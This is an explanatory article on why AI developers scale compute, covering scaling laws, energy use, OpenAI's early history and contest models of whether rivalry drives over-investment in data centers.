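# Competition between AI developers and the choice of compute-intensive scaling

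## What is compute scaling, and why does it use so much energy?

Compute scaling is the practice of improving artificial intelligence (AI) systems by using more computing power, usually together with larger models and more data. In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing work that chips do, counted in arithmetic operations, and also the chips and data centers themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the companies with the most compute for building advanced AI, have all scaled compute. Scaling requires large amounts of electricity, money, land and water, and people disagree about how much of that demand comes from the technology and how much from rivalry between the companies.

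Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its work requires "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute is the company's largest operating expense.

### What developers do with compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Inference means running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task.

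Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Learning from the token takes about four more per parameter, so training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind researchers described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 10^23 operations, which is more than a million times the age of the universe in seconds.

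Training the model that customers use is only a small part of a developer's work. Developers first do smaller trial runs, test new ideas, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The sample is small, and the figures measure dollars, not operations (experiments tend to leave chips idle more often). Still, a training cost based only on the final run leaves out most of what the developer spent to produce the model.

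Inference takes much of the rest. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and about half for inference. The research share was higher in 2024. If the training runs that produced OpenAI's released models took the same share of the research budget in 2025 as in 2024, they accounted for only about a twentieth of its compute spending in 2025.

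### From chips to electricity

A chip draws power for as long as it works, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. The equipment around it also needs electricity, and Epoch AI breaks this overhead into three steps. A server draws about 1.53 times as much power as its chips alone. Networking and other computing equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and power delivery multiply it again by about 1.4. The chips therefore account for only about 40% of the site's total, and a chip that draws 1,000 watts adds about 2,400 watts to it, roughly the average draw of two American homes.

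Compute scaling uses so much energy because developers run many chips and keep them busy with training and experiments as well as chatbot messages. A single 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses less energy than running a microwave oven for ten seconds, according to Epoch AI. As of November 2026, the largest AI data center by power, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing equipment, not counting power for cooling. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

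Better chips slow the growth in power demand but don't stop it. OpenAI's data centers had about 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Over the same period, its computing power grew about 17-fold, by Epoch AI's estimate. Power per unit of computing therefore fell by almost half, but total power still rose more than ninefold. In the 2010s, data centers' electricity use grew slowly even though digital demand grew fast, largely because companies moved work out of inefficient server rooms and into modern facilities. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that the big AI developers are starting in modern facilities, so they cannot make the same saving.

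Companies at the frontier use only part of this electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller developers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media feeds, among others, probably used the rest. Rivalry between frontier developers can directly explain only their own share, and it can explain the rest only to the extent that others follow their example.

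### The scaling laws

Developers buy this much compute partly because they can forecast how much it will reduce a model's error. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how that error falls as compute, data or model size grows. Error here means how little probability the model gave, on average, to the token that actually came next, so a model that was always certain and always right would score zero.

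The first influential scaling law came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when a developer divides compute well between model size and data, error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Because that exponent is so small, ten times the compute cuts the error by only about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

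This simple curve has no floor, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend would have to flatten before the error reached zero. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model with unlimited data, because text is never wholly predictable. Many different words can reasonably follow "she opened the", for example. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited training. A and B set how large those two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a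 at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

Only the last two terms are reducible, and they shrink faster than the 2020 exponent might suggest. With the best division between N and D, their sum is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), or about −0.15. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 90 times the compute. The 30% and the 2020 figure of 11% conflict less than they seem to, because the 11% applies to the total error, including the part that can't be reduced. For Chinchilla, the formula gives an error of 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would reduce the total to about 1.86, a fall of 4%.

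Using ten times the compute to reduce error by 4% may still be worthwhile, since small differences in error can go with large differences in what a model can do. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their formula against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had taken about the same compute but had four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the data. Gopher's error under the formula is 1.99, less than 3% above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7% higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The result also shows that a developer could get a better model from the same compute by training a smaller model on more data.

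Such formulas summarize experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as local empirical models whose slopes can differ from one regime to another. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on the data behind it. The formula fit the full dataset well, but a version fitted only to the smaller training runs predicted the larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute grew. Developers extrapolate in the same way when they plan a run far larger than any before it.

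### How compute use has spread and grown

Both papers are now dated in that they cover only one kind of training and how to get the lowest error from a fixed budget. Developers have since found reasons to depart from that recipe. One is the cost of inference, since a smaller model is cheaper to run each time someone uses it. Hoffmann's results imply about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often go far beyond that ratio on purpose, accepting a less efficient training run to get a small model that is cheap to serve.

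In addition to initial training, developers now use compute in stages that the two papers did not cover. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each attempt requires running the model, so this training involves a great deal of inference. Developers also let finished models work through many intermediate steps before answering, a practice known as inference-time scaling. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from such techniques, with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. It also found that more compute in initial training continues to help.

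The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 5, 2026). It has doubled every 5.2 months and grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 over the whole period. At that rate, the millionfold increase in the 2020 example would take between eight and nine years. The growth has come from running more chips at once, better chips, and longer training runs. Training runs may stop getting longer around 2027, when Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months, beyond which they make little economic sense.

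The fivefold figure is somewhat uncertain because companies disclose little about their closed models, and Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that its data on them were sparse after early 2025. Individual models also depart from the trend. OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT before GPT-5, which did not follow that pattern.

### Who pays, and three claims about scaling

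A developer pays for its chips and electricity, but not for all the effects of using them. For example, when a data center runs gas turbines on its own site, people nearby breathe the exhaust. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people who take no part in the decision that causes it. A company with no rivals could cause the same harm, but competition could make it larger or smaller by changing how much developers build, how quickly, and with what source of power.

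Whether the harm is avoidable depends partly on what scaling is for. Several of these companies say that they are trying to build general systems, meaning AI that can do most kinds of cognitive work at a human level or above. Arguments about scaling as a route to such systems often run together three claims:

- Scaling is enough. Present methods will produce a general system if developers keep adding compute.
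- Scaling is necessary. No method will produce one without compute on a very large scale.
- Scaling is the fastest way. Other routes exist, and some may need far less compute, but they would take longer.

Scaling might be enough but unnecessary, if some undiscovered method could achieve the same results with a fraction of the chips. It might also be necessary but not enough, if general systems need new ideas as well as enormous compute. The scaling laws don't establish which is true, because their constants apply to particular training methods. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for methods with higher exponents. If both exponents rose to 0.5, halving the reducible error would take 16 times the compute instead of about 90.

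The effect of competition depends mainly on whether large-scale compute is necessary for building a general system or is only the fastest way to build one. If it is necessary, anyone who wants such a system must eventually pay for it, and rivalry can affect only the timing, how much work is duplicated and how carefully developers handle side effects. If it is only the fastest way, rivalry may be why developers choose it, because a developer that fears coming second has a reason to take the quick, expensive route, while a more patient one could wait for something cheaper. The following sections examine whether scaling is necessary, whether it is fastest, and what competition adds.

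## How did rival developers come to make the same bet on compute?

OpenAI's founders wanted to compete with Google before they believed that compute was the way to do it. In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

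At first this rivalry had little to do with chips. Musk warned in February 2016 that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was more likely to succeed each year, and that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people. He wrote that large computer clusters were worth having but "play a less important role". OpenAI published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024).

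### OpenAI's change of mind

By June 2017 Sutskever thought differently, because new methods let researchers combine hundreds of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training) on one experiment. Before these methods, laboratories with large clusters could run many experiments at once but could not run a single large experiment any faster, so university groups could keep up with Google. Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He estimated that the smallest cluster with which a laboratory could compete had grown 10- to 100-fold.

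OpenAI had evidence of its own from a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, testified in 2026 that the first version ran on 16 processor cores. He said the team doubled the cores every week and the program got twice as good each time. They kept going, "thinking this would peter out, but it never did", as Lawler and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom.

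In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk a longer case for buying hardware. He argued that if computers were too slow, no amount of cleverness would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). He did not think compute was enough, however, and listed several key ideas that the field still lacked. He expected AGI to need less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

In the same email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a second AI laboratory inside Google, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. Part of his reasoning would have applied even without competitors. He argued that researchers find it hard to keep an experiment in their heads when it runs for more than about ten days, so bigger models need more chips. But he also wanted OpenAI to have the best AI results each year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage",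 goals that make sense only if there are competitors.

OpenAI's founders often brought up Google when they discussed money. Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with plans for custom chips and a massive data center, though he added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race. On December 17, 2018, ten months after Musk had left, Altman told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively. Nine days later Musk, who thought the plans OpenAI could afford would leave it behind, put its chance of staying relevant beside Google at 0% and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

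In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI said in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) that it created the company because its leaders had realized in 2017 that they needed billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors a little more than $90 million.

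OpenAI had reasons to tell the story that way. It selected and redacted these emails while Musk was suing it over the change, and a need for compute is a more sympathetic motive than a wish for profit. (The jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.) But the emails also show Sutskever and Brockman admitting, in September 2017, that they had let "the idea of financial return" within two or three years drive their decisions in the negotiations. Sutskever's case for chips was also a request for money from Musk, a donor who feared DeepMind. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Sutskever may have written more about Google to him than he would have to somebody else.

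Even so, the order of events is fairly clear. The wish to beat Google came first, but the technical results of 2017, not that wish, led to large clusters. The rivalry then pushed up the amount of money OpenAI thought it had to raise.

### How the evidence spread

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made part of the case public. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then researchers at the company, found that the compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Had it doubled every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in chips, it would have grown only sevenfold.

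The "AI and Compute" trend showed how much compute laboratories had used, but not how much they gained from each increase. Compute could have grown that fast because the gains were worthwhile or because laboratories wanted to outdo each other. The trend also stopped holding at about the time OpenAI published it. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimates that compute in the largest runs grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. Google and OpenAI were rivals throughout those three years, so rivalry was evidently not enough to keep compute growing at the earlier rate.

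Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used the history of AI to argue for relying on compute. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge into their programs, and how general methods that relied on more computing later overtook these programs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month, in *A Better Lesson*, that people still design much of the structure that such systems, including image-recognition networks, need to work.

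Even if Sutton is right, his essay doesn't justify a spending race. His argument depends on the steady fall in the price of computing, and he recommends methods that can use more compute as it gets cheaper. A patient laboratory could follow that advice on a flat budget. A developer needs another reason to increase its spending, such as a rival or a large and immediate payoff.

Two papers published in 2020 gave rival developers public evidence that more compute produced better models. In January, Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law, which predicted only a model's error. In May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues, described OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, or half of what Chinchilla later took. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could attempt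 a new task, such as translation or simple arithmetic, with no further training. The team trained eight models of different sizes, and the larger ones were generally better at this.

Developers did not all weigh that evidence independently. Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish worked on both papers and then left OpenAI to found Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. When OpenAI and Anthropic agree about scaling, they do so partly because the same people did the research behind both companies' plans.

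### Google after ChatGPT

Google was scaling up its language models before ChatGPT existed. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. By the usual formula, training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, eight times as many as GPT-3.

OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and within weeks the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In April it merged Google Brain and DeepMind into one laboratory, Google DeepMind, to speed up its work. The two groups had drawn on the same chips, and Sutskever had heard in 2017 that Brain's experiments were using up DeepMind's quotas.

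Competition from OpenAI therefore explains Google's hurry, and probably the reorganization, but it can't explain why Google took up scaling. It may well have affected how much compute Google bought afterwards.

Musk started xAI, the forerunner of SpaceXAI, in March 2023. By then, the evidence for scaling was available in published papers, and several developers were already ahead. Both the evidence and the rivalry gave xAI reason to buy chips, and the public record doesn't show how much each influenced the decision.

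### From renting to building

OpenAI rented computing from Google until at least the end of 2018, when Altman told Musk that he was working on a move to Microsoft. Malay Mail (2025) reported that by late 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure over eight years, including Stargate, a $500 billion project with Oracle and SoftBank. That is about 140 times the upper limit Sutskever gave in 2017 for the cost of the hardware AGI would need. *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company now calls its sites "compute campuses".

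Anthropic has been more explicit about why it wants its own data centers. Its main compute suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. Forlini reported that Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own compute needs first and learn about its business from the capacity it orders. This rivalry gives Anthropic a reason to control its compute, which is separate from wanting more of it. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners will secure the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic will lease the compute.

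Anthropic has committed far more money to leases than to buying equipment of its own. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company bought only $482 million of property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its signed leases that had not yet begun came to about $321.4 billion at the end of June. Anthropic also still rents from competitors. Between May and October 2026, it agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 from Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX would be unlikely to lease that many chips to a rival if it cared only about winning.

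### What executives say

In July 2024 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent Alphabet, whether the industry might soon have built too much. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). He said that if Google overbuilt, it could use the equipment elsewhere in its business for years. He also gave a reason that, unlike the first, applies only to a company with competitors, which was that "not investing to be at the front" had much worse downsides.

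Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument about timing in September 2025. If superintelligence became possible in three years but Meta had built for five, he said, the company would be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history. He considered this a bigger risk than "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars", which he said would be "very unfortunate" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*). He named no rival, but being two years late would hurt Meta far more if a competitor were on time.

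Altman has put more weight on customers. In November 2025 he wrote that for OpenAI the risk of too little computing power was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much". CIOL reported that he cited limits on how much people could use OpenAI's products and the years it takes to build large sites.

Amodei has openly criticized the race while taking part in it. In late 2025 he accused some competitors of "yoloing", or betting recklessly, with their spending (Lyall, *The AI reckoning*). Within a year Anthropic had compute commitments of $895.4 billion, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Two months later, in *We Must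 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he conceded that a leading position like Anthropic's "also accelerates the field".

Some of the rivalry executives describe is between countries. In a policy paper on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic called compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models and urged democracies to keep their lead in it. Musk had used the same argument inside OpenAI in July 2017, when he forwarded an article about China's AI plans and called it perhaps "another reason to change course".

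### Reasons that would hold without rivals

The simplest reason to buy compute is that customers will pay for it. Pichai (2026) reports in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in a year on strong demand for AI infrastructure and services. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Parekh (2026) quotes a report in The Information that every server Anthropic switches on sooner "could be wildly profitable". A monopolist would also want those servers, though it might raise prices and build fewer.

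Demand only partly explains the bet. Customers use inference, which takes only about half of OpenAI's compute. Better models attract more customers, but part of that return on research is business taken from rivals. Demand also can't explain OpenAI's choice in 2017, when it had no product to sell.

Belief in the scaling laws would also encourage a developer with no rivals to invest in compute, because the laws make a big training run less risky. But they don't establish what lower error is worth, or whether to buy it this year or in five years at a lower price. They may also affect current budgets less than outsiders assume. The analyst who asked Pichai about overbuilding also asked whether models were about to stop improving, and Pichai answered that other improvements would sustain progress however the scaling question "plays out".

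A third reason concerns safety. A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could use to build more capable AI but have not yet done so. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years and developers hold their largest training runs constant for six, anyone who then breaks the limit can train with eight times the compute for the same money. Capability may then jump before society can adjust. Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that if AGI comes sooner, there will be less of an overhang and later systems will probably improve more gradually.

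The overhang argument has several weaknesses. It depends on the supply of chips being fixed, but large orders pay for new factories and chip designs. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments will lead to chips that nobody would otherwise have made, so anyone who then discovers a much more efficient method will have far more chips to run it on. Governments could also end a pause gradually by letting training runs grow in steps. And the danger comes largely from other people using the idle chips. A developer without rivals could scale up slowly if it worried about a sudden jump, so the argument relies more on rivalry than it seems to.

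The case for scaling early also depends on timing, so someone who once accepted it could reject it today. Amodei wrote in 2026 that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models are capable enough to learn from, he wants the extra time a slowdown would give.

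### How far to trust the stated reasons

All these executives had something to sell or someone to reassure. Pichai was talking to analysts who wanted to know whether the company would recover its spending. Two weeks before his interview, Zuckerberg had promised at a White House dinner that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States. A live microphone then caught him telling President Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Altman's post was partly a denial that OpenAI wanted a government bailout, but Senator Elizabeth Warren still wrote to the company that she was concerned it was laying the groundwork for government guarantees.

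Amodei's essays came out as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but points out that he was calling for a slowdown while his company led the race. A leader loses less than its rivals do if everyone slows down.

Professing a fear of falling behind is also convenient for executives. They can use it to argue to investors that the spending is unavoidable, and to governments that restrictions will help a competitor or China. An executive who mainly wanted to build a very large company could profess the same fear.

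Statements to shareholders deserve somewhat more trust, because companies can face lawsuits over false ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can automate AI research. But lawyers encourage companies to list every danger they can think of in such documents, so even this may overstate the pressure. Talks to employees may also exaggerate, because staff need motivating. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman described to OpenAI's employees in 2026 three possible endgames for AI, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs".

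None of these remarks shows what a developer would have spent if it had no rivals. The closest evidence is Anthropic's position on slowing down. It committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants limits on the pace of progress to cover the whole industry, which implies it would slow down if its competitors did. However, Anthropic gives up little by taking this position until its competitors agree to such limits.

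## Does competition make developers spend more on compute than is efficient?

A developer that fears coming second will probably buy more compute than it would without rivals, but the extra compute may still be worth its cost. Economists call spending over-investment when it exceeds the level that would give the greatest total benefit to society. This differs from a bubble, in which investors overestimate what a technology will earn. Rivals can over-invest even when they all forecast revenue correctly, because some of the business each one gains comes from the others.

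### A contest for a fixed prize

The simplest way to model this is as a contest, in which everyone pays for their effort and only the winner gets the prize. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard version in 1980 to study firms that lobby for government favors. Suppose that N equal firms compete for a prize worth V, and that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one firm spends x and its rivals together spend R, its expected profit is

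V × x/(x + R) − x

The firm gains by spending more until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × R/(x + R)^2 = 1. Since the firms are equal, R is (N − 1)x and total spending is Nx. Putting these into the condition gives

spending per firm = V(N − 1)/N^2

total spending = V(N − 1)/N

With a prize of $300 billion, two firms spend $75 billion each, or $150 billion in total, while five firms spend $48 billion each, or $240 billion in total. Adding rivals therefore lowers each firm's spending but raises the total, which reaches 80% of the prize with five firms. Each of the five has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $60 billion on average, so its expected profit after spending $48 billion is only $12 billion.

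If all five firms cut their spending by 90%, each would still have a 20% chance of winning, and together they would save $216 billion. But if only one firm made the cut, its chance would fall to about 2%.

These totals depend on how much spending affects a firm's chance of winning. If luck and talent matter more, so that a firm with twice a rival's budget is only about 1.4 times as likely to win, total spending by the five firms halves to $120 billion.

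### When spending also creates value

Assuming a fixed prize makes sense for lobbying, because a government license is worth the same however much firms spend to get it. In AI, that assumption overstates the waste. A losing developer's data center can still run models for users, and more compute can produce better models and more customers for the whole industry.

Suppose, for example, that the industry's total revenue, in billions of dollars, is 20 times the square root of its total spending, so that quadrupling the spending doubles the revenue. The industry's total profit would be highest if it spent $100 billion, which would bring in $200 billion. But if five rivals divide the revenue in proportion to what each one spends, they will spend $324 billion and take in $360 billion. The last dollar each rival spends brings it one dollar of revenue, of which about 56 cents is new to the industry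 and 44 cents is taken from the other four.

The five firms together spend more than three times the amount that would be best for the industry. The extra $224 billion brings in another $160 billion of revenue, so the industry's net loss is $64 billion.

Revenue also leaves out part of the benefit, because customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it. Suppose that the firms in this example collect only half of what their products are worth to society. The best total is then $400 billion, so five rivals spending $324 billion spend too little. A single firm without rivals would spend $100 billion, which is much worse. The five over-invest only if they collect more than about 56% of the benefit. (Pollution and other costs to outsiders would reduce the benefit, and with it the best amount to spend.)

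Rivalry raises spending in all of these cases. Whether it raises spending above the efficient level depends on how quickly returns diminish and how much of the benefit developers collect.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt use the term "business-stealing effect" for the revenue that a firm takes from others. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) applies their idea to AI, arguing that developers replace their models before society has got full value from them. A monopolist would also replace its models, but probably more slowly, since it would be destroying its own profits from the old ones.

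### Building early and building big

In the simple contest, all firms choose their spending at the same time, but real developers order chips and power years ahead. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established firm might scare off newcomers by building more capacity than it needs. Newcomers would expect the firm to flood the market and push prices down. Avinash Dixit added in 1980 that the threat works only if the firm would want to carry it out. Once a firm has paid for a factory, it can't get the money back, so making more goods costs it only materials and labor. A newcomer who realizes this may stay away. In Dixit's version, the firm uses all the capacity it builds, so busy AI data centers don't rule out this motive.

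Some features of the AI industry fit this account. Chips, grid equipment and electricity are scarce, and a developer that reserves them early leaves less for others. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, warns in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that shortages may increase over-investment because firms lock in future capacity through long contracts.

But a commitment deters rivals only if it is hard to undo, and many of these commitments are not. The BIS notes that long data center leases often contain exit clauses. Anthropic can withdraw from a $45 billion deal with the data center company Nscale if a project in West Virginia runs late, according to Parekh. Chips also lose value quickly, so capacity built this year can discourage rivals for only a few years. And some owners rent capacity to their competitors, as SpaceX does to Anthropic. Early building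 may have kept smaller companies out, but that is hard to observe because there is little evidence of companies that never entered the market.

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of food and drink industries, describes a process that fits AI research better. When firms sold nearly identical goods, such as salt, a larger market had room for more firms. But when they competed through advertising, each firm spent more on it as the market grew, because the customers were worth more in total, and a few large firms continued to dominate. Advertising is a fixed cost, so it doesn't rise automatically with each item sold.

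The cost of developing an AI model is also fixed, because training takes the same compute whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do. On Sutton's account, we would expect research budgets to grow with the market while the number of frontier developers stays small, and both have happened. The account applies less well to inference, which costs more as use grows. It also doesn't imply that the spending is wasteful, since a larger research budget gives customers a better model, while more advertising may give them very little.

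### How much the companies are spending

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimated that a large AI data center site costs about $41 billion per gigawatt of power. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for computing equipment, and the rest for buildings and power infrastructure. The cost may be rising. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that a new gigawatt of capacity using Nvidia's designs could soon cost $80 billion to $100 billion, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao 2026, *重估算力大基建繁荣*).

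The combined annual capital spending of five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projected that it would exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, surpass the cash from their operations. If developers finish the 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects in the United States by 2032, investment will average about 3.6% of the country's economic output each year. The railroad boom peaked at 2.2%, according to Parekh. But Parekh also reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the planned US pipeline is credible.

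Companies' own forecasts are close to Van Nieuwerburgh's projection. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked what four of the five told investors they would spend in 2026:

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
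| Microsoft | more than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | more than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These totals leave out Oracle and include some spending unrelated to AI. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July figure, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

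The simple contest doesn't predict an arms race, in which each company raises its budget because the others did, even though the rise in all four forecasts during the year looks like one. Suppose four rivals raise their combined spending on the $300 billion prize from $192 billion to $220 billion. The fifth firm's best reply is to cut its own spending from $48 billion to about $37 billion, because each dollar now buys a smaller chance of winning. All five would raise their budgets together only if they came to see the prize as larger.

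Rising budgets are better evidence that companies expect more from AI than that they are copying one another. Competition could still be part of the reason, because if executives become convinced that the leader will gain a permanent advantage, the expected reward for coming first grows even if total demand for AI doesn't.

### The BIS estimate

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, estimates how large over-investment would be if developers are in such a contest. In the model, firms compete over time for a few dominant positions that bring most of the revenue. As in the simple contest, each firm considers its own chance of winning and ignores how its spending reduces its rivals' chances. Firms can borrow and buy stakes in one another. The return on investment depends on how productive AI turns out to be.

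Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's numbers using company accounts and publicly disclosed deals. Under what the paper calls a conservative baseline, the firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. This rises to about three times when demand is less elastic, meaning customers buy only a little more when prices fall. Extra capacity then mostly lowers prices and moves customers from one developer to another, so competition is closer to a contest for a fixed prize.

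If developers spend 1.5 times the efficient amount, a third of their spending is excessive, and the rest would be worthwhile even without a race. Of the $800 billion projected for 2026, the excess would be about $270 billion. If they spend three times the efficient amount, it would be about $530 billion. These figures are rough illustrations, because Rungcharoenkitkul's ratios describe the whole boom, not a single year.

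We also can't infer from the ratios how much less a monopolist would spend, since it might build less than the efficient amount to keep prices high.

The most important assumption is that a few winners will take most of the market. The company data help set the size of the contest, but they don't test that assumption. Customers now divide their business among several developers. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that large models lack the network effects that made earlier internet platforms into monopolies. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, but a chatbot's answers don't improve much because a user's friends have accounts. If that remains true, the advantage of coming first may be modest.

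The assumption that the market is winner-take-most would be more realistic if a leading model helped its developer build the next one faster. RAND, a research organization, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in general AI that becomes lasting and reinforces itself. No developer has shown that it has such an advantage. But budgets depend on what executives believe about the prize, and several talk as though being late would be disastrous. They could spend as if the market were winner-take-most even if it is not.

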